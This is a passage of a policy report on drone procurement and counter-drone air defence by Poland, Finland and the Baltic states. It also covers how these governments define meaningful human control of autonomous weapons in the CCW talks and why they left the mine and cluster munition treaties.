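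Lithuania has taken a similar approach. Its five manufacturers tested their drones in Ukraine before the 2024 order, and contracts for the two armies then covered the same type. That year the army bought surveillance drones in contracts worth nearly 36 million euros, and the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence stressed that the smallest, the Parrot Anafi UKR, suited the demands of electronic warfare. In August 2026 Lithuania was also seeking to make Ukrainian drones on its own territory, according to LRT's *Lithuania seeks to produce Ukrainian drones under bilateral defence agreement* (2026).

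The donations gave Lithuania and Latvia manufacturers whose products had passed or failed in front of Ukrainian soldiers. They did not create the requirement for resistance to jamming, since any army that followed the war would have asked for it. Six companies passed the Latvian trials in the autonomy tender, and a ministry that relied on its own range would have thought all six good enough, but five of them then failed in Ukraine.

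Resistance to jamming need not weaken human control. A better antenna strengthens it, because the pilot keeps the picture for longer, and alternative navigation does not affect the choice of target. The public tender texts put much of this under "autonomous operation". Bidders in the coalition's later tender for reconnaissance drones had to register on a British government portal to see the technical requirements. If the strike tender worked the same way, outsiders cannot tell whether the coalition asked for an abort function.

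Latvia announced the "autonomously guided" drones on 28 July 2025 and ten weeks later called meaningful human control indispensable. Donating the drones is consistent with that statement if a Ukrainian pilot chooses each target. But Ukraine's army decides how to use the drones once they arrive, and Ukraine has since tested systems that select targets by themselves. Latvia could require that a human choose the targets of the drones it donates. It has not made any such condition public, and it would find one hard to impose because it regards Ukraine's defence as its own.

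Frequent software updates may cause the most trouble for legal review. In 2026 Robertas Kaunas, Sakalienė's successor as defence minister, asked Lithuanian drone makers whether they could update their software every two to three months, as he had seen was necessary in Ukraine. Most updates will improve navigation or radio performance, but one could add software that picks targets, as happened with the Warmate. Lawyers cannot repeat a full Article 36 review that often for several models at once. The ministry would need a rule for which changes trigger a new review, and would have to require manufacturers to disclose any change to how a drone selects targets.

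## Automated defence against drones on the eastern border

The five states will probably first let software fire by itself in air defence, because a crew defending a town against incoming drones may have a minute or less to respond. Most of the attack weapons they have bought give a person time to choose the target.

### The incursions

Around 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025. Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, called the scale of the incursion unprecedented in her speech to the Security Council, *Russia’s violation of Polish airspace only strengthens the unity between NATO nations*. Major airports closed, and people received warnings to take shelter. Polish and NATO air defences intercepted several of the drones, which they had never done over Poland before.

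Fighter jets are a costly way to stop small drones. A modern air-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand dollars, and some of the drones that came down in Poland carried no explosives.

The neighbouring states have had different kinds of incidents. In July 2025 a drone carrying explosives flew into Lithuania from Belarus. Estonia reported on 19 September that three piloted Russian MiG-31 fighters had spent about 12 minutes in its airspace. In October, balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes repeatedly forced Vilnius airport to close. In November the Group of Five, which includes Poland and other large European military powers, planned to send counter-drone forces to Finland and Belgium, as Höller (2025) reported in *EU nations boost drone defense, pledge more US weapons for Ukraine*.

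A defence system on this border therefore has to tell an armed drone from a decoy, a crewed jet and a load of cigarettes.

### From drone wall to interceptors

European officials first spoke of a "drone wall", a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors along the eastern border. Firms were competing for a place in it before the end of September 2025, according to *EU vows haste in ‘drone wall’ plan for eastern borders* (Höller, 2025). The European Commission soon renamed it the European Drone Defence Initiative and aimed to have it fully working by the end of 2027.

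Progress has been uneven. In September 2026 the EU Council approved five joint defence projects in areas including drones, air and missile defence and the eastern border, making their first stage eligible for EU money (The Brussels Times, *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security*, 2026). But a confidential EU report found that only a third of counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030, although investment grew sixfold in 2025. The reasons it gives are fragmented procurement and an industry that struggles to keep pace with drone technology (Euronews, *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns*, 2026). NATO's own plan, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, should reach a first counter-drone capability in 2027 (Adamowski, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, 2026).

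Poland has gone furthest with its own money. In January 2026 it ordered SAN, an anti-drone system that joins existing weapons together:

- 35-millimetre and 30-millimetre cannon
- turrets with 12.7-millimetre machine guns
- guided rockets
- Merops interceptor drones from the United States
- jammers

SAN also needs 300 vehicles to carry this equipment. The Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg has a SAN contract worth 16 billion kroner, about 1.4 billion euros, according to Großwald's *Kongsberg to Build a Counter-Drone Plant in Pomerania for Poland's SAN Programme* (2026). That is more than all the firm drone orders Poland placed between 2021 and 2025 combined.

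The first SAN deliveries were due by the end of 2026, but the defence ministry now expects them in 2027. InternetUA's *Польща відклала постачання систем ППО San для боротьби з російськими дронами* (2026) ("Poland has postponed deliveries of the San air defence system against Russian drones") cites a Polish press report that the delay is probably due to Skyview, the software that combines the parts into one system. Analysts say some deliveries might still arrive on time. Kongsberg's new Polish plant, which will cost more than 200 million zlotys, is due to start series production only in the first half of 2028.

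The cannon and rockets already existed when Poland ordered SAN. The software is unfinished, and it will largely determine how much work the crew does because it links what the sensors detect to the weapons that can respond.

Detection equipment is also delayed. In 2024 Poland ordered four aerostats, which are tethered balloons with radar, and expected them in 2026. They will now arrive in two years at the earliest, according to Niezalezna.pl's *Systemy antydronowe dla Polski opóźnione. Dotrą dopiero za dwa lata* (2026) ("Anti-drone systems for Poland delayed. They will not arrive for two years"). The army has received more launchers for Pilica+, a short-range system that combines missiles with 23-millimetre guns. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska ma coraz więcej środków do zwalczania dronów* (2026) ("Poland has more and more means of fighting drones") gives the launchers a range of 25 kilometres.

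Interceptor drones are a cheaper alternative to missiles. Polish soldiers have practised with the Surveyor, the drone that Merops uses. Latvia has bought interceptors from Origin Robotics, the maker of the BEAK. In Tallinn, Frankenburg Technologies is developing a small missile that should cost far less than existing ones.

### One interception

Suppose an attack drone flies towards a Polish town at 180 kilometres an hour. A radar in the town detects it 15 kilometres away, five minutes before it would arrive. The defenders have an interceptor drone that flies at 250 kilometres an hour.

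| Step | Time since detection | Drone's distance from the town | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 s | 15 km | The radar reports a moving object |
| Classification | 60 s | 12 km | Software judges from speed, height and radar echo that it is an attack drone, and the operator checks flight data and a camera |
| Assignment | 80 s | 11 km | Software proposes a weapon |
| Launch | 100 s | 10 km | The operator approves, and the interceptor takes off |
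| Terminal guidance | 175 s | 6.3 km | With 1 km left between them, the interceptor's own sensor takes over |
| Impact | 183 s | 5.8 km | The interceptor hits or misses |

The operator can abort until shortly before impact, as long as the link to the interceptor works. If the interceptor misses, the drone is still almost two minutes from the town, which is enough time for another attempt. When a single drone approaches at this speed, a person has time to approve every shot.

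If 20 such drones arrive together, a single operator has 100 seconds to classify them all, assign weapons and approve the launches, or five seconds per drone. Four operators sharing the work would have 20 seconds per drone. Letting the first wave come closer would give them more time but fewer chances to try again.

Late detection, like a large attack, leaves the crew less time to look at each target. If hills hide a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour until it is five kilometres away, it arrives 100 seconds after detection. A jet-powered drone at 600 kilometres an hour covers the full 15 kilometres in 90 seconds. Radar on a balloon can detect drones over hills and trees, which gives the crew more time, so the missing aerostats matter for human control as well as for defence.

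When operators have too little time to approve each shot, the usual solution is to let the software fire unless someone stops it. An operator who is tired, distracted or overwhelmed then lets the software shoot at whatever it has misclassified, whereas the same operator would let a drone through if each shot needed approval.

An army can also combine automatic fire with individual approval. The crew might allow automatic fire only during a mass attack while the airspace is closed, and approve each shot at all other times. The most important decision is then to switch on the automatic mode, and the person who makes it probably does not yet know which objects will appear.

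### Why defence against objects is easier to accept

Many governments that insist on human control over attacks still want air defence to react automatically, mainly because a drone has nobody aboard who might be wounded or surrendering. Even the two additions that the ICRC wanted in the Geneva text would let a battery shoot down missiles and military drones by itself.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would have limited autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and required a way to deactivate them in time, or a mechanism such as self-destruction. A battery beside an airport can meet those conditions far more easily than a munition that searches for trucks 100 kilometres away. The battery's crew can learn the local flight paths, mark the villages on the map and switch the system off.

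Waiting for a better picture also carries different risks. An artillery crew that waits may let an enemy truck escape, while an air defence crew that waits may let a drone hit a block of flats.

These are good reasons for giving up human approval of each shot, but they hold only if the target is an unmanned military object. The software acts on its classification of the target, which may be wrong.

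### Mistakes the distinction does not prevent

Airliners follow filed routes and broadcast their identity, so a system connected to air traffic control should rarely confuse one with a drone. Closing airports, as Poland did in September 2025, removes most of the remaining risk, but no country can do that every night. Human approval does not always prevent mistakes. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An automatic mode, however, would remove the chance that a crew member notices such a mistake.

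Crewed helicopters can be hard to tell apart from drones because they may fly as low and as slowly as an attack drone. Rescue crews and border guards fly them on ordinary nights, and during an incursion the defenders' own pilots may be using them to hunt drones. A transponder identifies the helicopter unless it fails or the pilot turns it off to avoid revealing the aircraft's position.

In the best-known case, during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The system had classified the returning aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew accepted this, so they thought they were firing at an unmanned target. Checking a camera image before each shot would prevent many such errors, but not in fog or at the distances where interceptor missiles work best.

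The balloons that closed Vilnius airport were unmanned civilian objects. Shooting one down might be a reasonable police measure, but it would not be an attack on a military object, and the argument that drones are like missiles does not apply. Hobby drones and the drones a power company uses to inspect its cables raise the same difficulty.

Weapons that target drones rather than people can still kill people on the ground. An attack drone that comes down short of its target may explode where it lands, and shells that miss a low-flying drone can hit whatever is behind it. A house in the Polish village of Wyryki lost its roof during the September 2025 incursion, though nobody was hurt. Tomasz Siemoniak, a Polish minister, said a week later that everything pointed to a missile fired by a Polish aircraft.

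Choosing when to fire can reduce this danger. If a drone is flying at 50 metres a second, waiting 20 seconds moves the wreckage a kilometre further on, perhaps from a village to a field. A crew can set no-fire zones beforehand, and software can probably apply them more reliably than a person in a hurry. It is less clear that software should decide whether to override them, for instance when the drone is heading for a hospital just beyond the village. It may also be safest to leave an unarmed decoy alone, but a system set to destroy everything it recognises as a drone would fire at it.

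Frequent software updates make these systems harder to check. Andrius Kubilius, the European defence commissioner, wants "design cycles in weeks, not months", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU and Ukraine join forces to fast-track drone defence innovation* (2026). Developers will often update counter-drone software to recognise new kinds of drone, and each such update changes what the system will shoot at. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for a legal review of modifications with a significant effect on target identification. A ministry that updated its classifier every few weeks would have to test each version against helicopters and light aircraft before using it in automatic mode.

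### Does the Geneva text cover air defence?

Paragraph 25 of the set of elements, as the Chair explained it, covers systems based on what they can do and makes no exception for defensive weapons. China proposed limiting the characterisation to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", which would have left out most counter-drone weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August 2026, In den Bosch objected that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved extremely effective against tanks.

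The example fits SAN closely. Its cannon and machine guns could also hit soldiers on the ground, and an interceptor with an explosive charge can kill. If the software can find, choose and attack targets by itself, these weapons seem to fall within the paragraph, even if Poland uses them only against drones. SAN's jammers probably do not, because they cannot kill anyone directly.

The exclusion for targets that people have chosen themselves covers some uses of these defences. According to the United Nations record of 1 September, Norway understood it to apply to a single, highly individualised target, or to a group that is together in space and time, such as a particular convoy on a particular road. An operator who clicks on one radar track has chosen a target in this sense, and perhaps so has one who orders fire on a tight formation. Twenty drones spread along a border are not a group on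 Norway's reading, and a battery that fires at anything it classifies as a drone selects its own targets. A system that can operate either way falls within the paragraph under the Chair's capability test, though a government could still cite the exclusion for a night when operators picked every target.

Paragraph 25 would not ban air defence, but the rules on human control would apply, and how far they restrict it depends on how they are interpreted. Türkiye reads paragraph 36(d) as accepting autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand, expressly including "self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. A tank that shoots down an incoming rocket is protecting itself, but Türkiye did not say whether "self-protection" also covers protecting others, as a SAN battery does when it guards an airport.

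Czechia, which is not one of the five countries in this report, made the clearest request to exempt air defence. Its delegate asked that the text not automatically cover defensive systems that respond to incoming threats under strict time limits, and named air and missile defence and vehicle active protection systems. Finland, which spoke just before, accepted the Chair's wording of paragraph 25 as it stood and asked for no exception.

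It is unclear whether Poland or the Baltic states made a similar request, since much of the bargaining took place in informal consultations. They could also have made one in written submissions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists joint draft articles that these four states submitted with others, and a separate paper on the "human element" from a group that included Finland. Poland has spent so much on SAN that it has at least as much reason as Czechia to want an exception.

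An exception is still possible. The December 2025 draft left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Türkiye noted before the adoption that the characterisation does not prejudge future understandings. When drafting resumes in 2027, the word "defensive" will cause difficulty because a government can apply it to almost any weapon, including a munition that seeks out rocket launchers before they fire. An exception for unmanned targets inside a marked area with closed airspace would be narrower and easier to check.

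Even a well-drafted exception would not cover peacetime, when the five states are most likely to use these weapons. The negotiators limited the set of elements to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, and Poland is not at war with Russia. Lawyers could argue over whether shooting down 20 drones creates an armed conflict, but a crew that fires at an unidentified aircraft on an ordinary night is bound mainly by aviation and human rights law. The Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

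## What the five states meant by human control before and after 2022

The five governments define human control broadly enough that software that shoots down drones by itself is compatible with their statements on it. If they adopted that definition only after February 2022, the war changed their principles; otherwise, it mainly turned a theoretical point into an everyday one. Russia's invasion may also have made them warier of arms control in general, since all five gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

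### The texts side by side

The table compares what each government said on record about what people must control, whether someone must supervise the weapon or be able to stop it, and whether existing law is enough. It also shows whether each government mentioned Russia or deterrence.

| | What people control | Abort or supervision | Is existing law enough? | Russia or deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
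| Estonia, 2019 | Each use, judged beforehand, plus earlier checks | Not required | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Estonia, early 2023 | All phases of a weapon's life | Not specified | Yes, with non-binding additions if needed | Not part of the legal argument |
| Finland, 2019 | Varies with the weapon and the situation | Not specified | Wants a political document | Not mentioned |
| Finland, 2024 | The mission: targets, area and time | Constant link not always needed | No, states need further rules | Self-defence, but not Russia |
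| Poland, 2019 | Certain functions, and the software's training | Supervision of the learning process | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Poland, 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Warns against over-regulation | Russia |
| Latvia, 2025 | "The use of force" | Not specified | Wants guiding principles | Russia |
| Lithuania, 2025 | Military AI in general | "Appropriate oversight" | Prefers non-binding principles | Deterrence |

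Only the two Finnish rows allow a firm comparison, because Finland described its view of autonomous weapons in some detail in both periods. Poland spoke about autonomous weapons in 2019 but mostly about military AI in 2025, so its rows cover different subjects. The later Estonian row relies on Idarand's account, not on a government text.

There is hardly any evidence of Latvia's and Lithuania's positions before 2022. Kayser and Beck found no statement by either at the GGE's 2019 meetings. Latvia, Estonia and Finland spoke in the general exchange of 2018, but the United Nations list (2018) includes neither Lithuania nor Poland. The 2019 rows for Finland and Poland draw on extracts that Kayser and Beck chose for a peace organisation, so either government may have mentioned Russia in a passage they left out. With so few texts, one more national speech could change the result for any state except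 perhaps Finland.

### Who decides, and when

Finland's 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, published by the General Assembly, defines autonomy in nearly the same words as its 2018 paper with Estonia. The limit on what Finland would accept also changed little, since the systems it wanted to outlaw in 2024 closely resemble those the 2018 paper called "independent".

In March 2019 Finland asked that operators have enough information about the weapon, the surroundings and how the two interact. By 2024 it had added a mission framework that is more demanding, at least on paper.

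Finland's 2024 reply also leaves out the word "control" and refers only to human involvement, approval and decisions. In 2019 Finland wanted human control "to a level that preserves human agency". The change was probably a matter of drafting rather than a retreat, since Finland signed Brazil's joint statement of September 2025, which uses the word.

In 2019, Poland's delegates wanted the GGE to agree on "critical levels of functions which should never be transferred beyond human control". They did not list the functions, so it is unclear whether they meant the choice of a target. They also suggested "human parenting", in which people supervise how a system learns under a code of conduct derived from IHL. Poland thought that such a system might be more predictable than a human. This kind of control takes place in a laboratory, possibly years before anybody fires the weapon.

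Narrower definitions existed at the time. Ireland told the same session that a human being should be the "sole decision maker in the targeting process". Luxembourg wanted meaningful control above all when a weapon selects a target and applies lethal force. Kayser and Beck report that the European Parliament had called in 2018, by an 82 per cent majority, for meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, "including during deployment". Estonia, Finland and Poland knew these positions but did not adopt them.

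The broad view was not limited to countries near Russia. The Netherlands argued in 2019 that several people share control over an attack. One sets the objective, others choose the weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and no single operator controls everything. In this view, a weapon with autonomous functions changes how people divide the work but does not remove them from it. The Dutch called this shared control "meaningful human control", so the word "meaningful" does little to specify what kind of control a state requires.

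### Stopping a weapon after launch

Some governments did insist on an abort function before 2022. Austria said in 2019 that people must be able to override the system. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg jointly listed the "impossibility to interrupt or deactivate the autonomous mode" as a serious problem in itself. Belgium added that a longer mission over a larger area makes it less certain when, where and why an attack will happen.

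None of the five states called for an abort button in the texts compared here. In 2019 the Permanent Mission of Estonia asked for a combination of human interventions, which a state could provide without an abort button. The five therefore had no earlier promise on this point to break once the war began.

Finland's 2024 reply is looser here than those of its closest partners. France and Finland both ask for human approval of any substantial change to the mission's parameters, in nearly the same words, as expected after their joint paper of 2022. But France also wants people to remain able to monitor a system's reliability and usability while it is deployed, and Germany wants people to be "continuously able to exercise control". Finland makes no such demand, and says that meaningful human involvement does not always need a constant connection, which France's reply does not say.

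This sentence is the one most likely to reflect the war. By May 2024, people in European defence generally knew that jamming was cutting drones off from their pilots in Ukraine. But the idea behind the sentence dates from the 2018 paper, which did not require control at the moment of attack. Finland may have felt it needed to state a consequence that it could previously leave implicit.

### Did the war change the meaning?

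After 2022, Finland and Poland moved apart on the need for new rules. If the war in Ukraine had changed what the five states mean by control, their positions should have shifted in roughly the same direction. In 2019 Finland wanted a political document reaffirming states' existing obligations, perhaps with a standing group of experts under the CCW. By 2024 it thought states needed additional regulation, and it was willing to accept a binding treaty.

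Poland held that "we already have a legally binding instrument which is IHL", but it favoured an outcome document that "regulates the development and use" of autonomous weapons. In March 2025 it warned against over-regulation of military AI. Estonia's position hardly changed until at least early 2023. It had conceded in 2019 that autonomous functions create uncertainty about how to interpret the law, and it still saw no need for a treaty.

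The war has clearly changed what these governments talk about in New York, but their references to Russia and deterrence are weak evidence that their idea of human control has changed. Estonia's 2019 statement was a short technical contribution in Geneva, whereas Latvia and Poland mentioned Russia in the First Committee and Lithuania called AI a cornerstone of deterrence in the Security Council, where diplomats routinely discuss wars and threats. When Lithuania wrote specifically about military AI in April 2025, it referred only to "irresponsible States". Finland did not name Russia in 2024 either.

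The evidence fits better with the view that Estonia and Finland had understood human control broadly since 2018 and that the war made this broad meaning important. When they wrote their paper, they had few weapons to which it applied, and Estonia did not buy its long-range loitering munitions until five years later. Poland is a partial exception because it had ordered its first large batch of Warmates in 2017, but a Warmate operator normally picks the target from the video.

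Official statements on human control should be read with caution because broad wording can stay the same while its meaning changes. A Finnish diplomat who said in 2019 that control "varies throughout the weapons' operating cycle" may have imagined a pilot watching a screen, while a colleague who repeats the phrase in 2026 may imagine a munition that searches for targets without an operator for half an hour. Only doctrine, training manuals and the instructions to drone crews would show the difference.

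The 2018 paper by Estonia and Finland is also an imperfect starting point. It shows what they thought before the full-scale invasion, but they already had reason to worry about Russia, which had annexed Crimea in 2014, and the war in eastern Ukraine was in its fifth year.

Neither explanation can be tested for Latvia or Lithuania. In 2025 Latvia declared meaningful human control "indispensable", a statement at least as strong as anything the five states said before 2022. If Latvia's position changed, it may therefore have moved towards more control.

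The EU's texts cover all five states but show little about what each meant by human control. The European Union (2021) wanted states to deploy lethal autonomous weapons only with an "appropriate/sufficient" level of human control, which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. In 2025 it preferred "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Both phrases leave the amount of control open, which is probably necessary in a text that has to suit both Austria and Poland.

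### Leaving the mine and cluster munition treaties

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them. Russia never joined. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. They also promised to comply with international humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians. Two weeks later Finland announced that it intended to withdraw. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

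The parliaments agreed by large majorities. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the United Nations:

- **Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania** gave notice together on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December.
- **Finland** gave notice on 10 July 2025 and left on 10 January 2026.
- **Poland** gave notice on 20 August 2025 and left on 20 February 2026.

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and can kill civilians years later. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal, the first by any state, took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuanian ministers argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out weapons that Russia uses.

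Under both treaties, if a state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. This explains some of the hurry, because a government that thinks it may need mines has to leave in peacetime.

New Zealand and Norway were among the states that objected to the withdrawals. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty. Opponents argue that these treaties exist for wartime, so a state that leaves when war looks likely defeats their purpose. They also fear that other governments will find it easier to use mines once respectable democracies readopt them. The five could answer that a ban which binds only the defender may invite an attack and so lead to more civilian deaths. There is little evidence on whether mines would deter Russia, but most recorded mine casualties are civilians.

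Of the five, only Poland acted in a way that fits the explanation that they have turned against arms control. The Baltic states abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2024, before they decided to leave the mine treaty, and almost certainly voted yes in December 2025, after they had given notice. Finland joined the call for negotiations on autonomous weapons about two months after giving notice on mines. Judging by the count in Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, thirteen other NATO members also joined. Poland gave notice in August 2025 and abstained that December.

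The five states also defend other treaties. In October 2025 Lithuania spoke in the First Committee for 49 states, including all five and New Zealand, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025). It reaffirmed the absolute prohibition of chemical weapons "under any circumstances" and accused Russia of breaking it in Ukraine. Poland drafts the committee's annual resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of the five wants chemical weapons, so they give up little by supporting the ban, but Poland would be unlikely to volunteer to draft the resolution if it distrusted arms control in general.

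Some of their wariness also predates the invasion. Finland and Poland were the last EU members to join the mine ban, both in 2012. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined the cluster munitions treaty. Idarand reports that in the Estonian Military Academy's survey, published a month before the invasion, 77 per cent of respondents doubted that governments could agree on armed unmanned vehicles. The five seem to resist bans on weapons they expect to need against Russia, particularly bans that Russia has not accepted.

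The comparison with autonomous weapons fails in several ways. The mine treaty barred the five states from using an existing weapon, and leaving it allowed them to use that weapon again. The General Assembly resolutions banned nothing, and the two-tier approach would ban little that their armies want. Idarand also points out that supporters of the mine and cluster munition treaties negotiated them outside the CCW, mainly to escape its consensus rule. The talks on autonomous weapons are still inside the CCW, and Russia takes part in them. The Baltic states may have disliked the New York forum partly because it could have led to a similar process outside the CCW.

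All five states remain bound by the CCW's Amended Protocol II, which generally requires armies to mark, fence and guard anti-personnel minefields or use mines that destroy themselves after a set time. People decide where the mines go and for how long, but not who sets them off. The comparison with mines is useful in this respect, because Finland's mission framework for autonomous weapons works in much the same way. Governments that have just regained the right to lay anti-personnel mines also seem unlikely to accept the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

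### Whether flexible wording leaves anything to control

In 2018 the GGE listed the words that delegates had used for the human role, and Kakko reproduces the list. Its four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns can be combined into 192 phrases, from "ensuring meaningful human control" to "preserving a minimum level of human validation". Campaigners suspect that some governments like having so many phrases because a state can support human control without accepting any particular duty.

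Human Rights Watch set out the objection in a statement on the Chair's draft in May 2025. It argued that an off switch is useful only if the operator has time to use it, and that the value of limits set in advance depends on how good and how recent they are. It did not demand absolute control, but said people should exercise control at the time of the attack and not long before. Because the situation changes quickly, someone has to judge at that point whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

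Human Rights Watch also thinks that the control available over a weapon should determine in which contexts an army may use it, whereas governments say that the context determines how much control the weapon needs. Its example was cluster munitions, which their defenders used to call safe against tanks in a desert. Armies that owned them then repeatedly fired them into cities and towns.

The example has some force against Lithuania, which left the cluster munitions treaty while promising to respect humanitarian law. It applies less well to drones, because software can keep a munition inside a set boundary, while nothing in a cluster bomb prevents a crew from dropping it on a town. However, people set that boundary, and an army under pressure can change it.

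A related complaint is that some prohibitions cover almost nothing. In 2021 some governments wanted to ban only systems designed to operate "outside any framework of human command and control". Article 36's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* rejects this boundary as unable to withstand close scrutiny. An officer who launches a weapon has already placed it within a chain of command. Finland's first tier has the same weakness. Human Rights Watch wanted an express ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful control. The draft included duties to exercise control but did not make clear that a weapon that makes control impossible is unlawful.

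Stop Killer Robots considers a user's working understanding of a system a key component of control. In August 2026 it urged states to strengthen the draft and not to cut it down (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). A few weeks later the negotiators removed predictability from the draft, although a user's understanding of a system partly depends on it.

The counterargument is that control at the planning level can satisfy the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and does not require anyone to watch the weapon arrive. Armies have long fired cruise missiles at targets that planners studied days earlier. France's 2024 reply gives this argument some substance by requiring that people have enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and that they limit the mission in time, space and objectives. Estonia's requirement of a confident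 commander rests on the same reasoning.

Much depends on how long the planner's information stays accurate. Suppose civilian cars cross a search area at random, on average one every ten minutes, and an officer launches a munition while the area is empty. The chance that at least one car has entered the area is about 10 per cent after one minute, 63 per cent after ten minutes and over 99 per cent after an hour.

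The officer can still make a lawful judgement before an hour-long flight, because the rule on proportionality concerns expected harm, and the officer can estimate how many cars will be on the road. The estimate may be quite good if the road is nearly always empty. But Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching and no link works, nobody can find this out during the flight, so the army has not broken the duty but has set up the attack so that the duty never arises.

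Planning-level control therefore works well for short flights over places where little changes, such as an empty forest, and for the last seconds of a drone's approach to a vehicle that a pilot has chosen, but it works poorly for long searches near people. The wording the five states have supported does not distinguish between these cases. Finland comes closest with its compulsory time limit, but it gives no figure, so a ten-minute search and a six-hour search could both meet the requirement.
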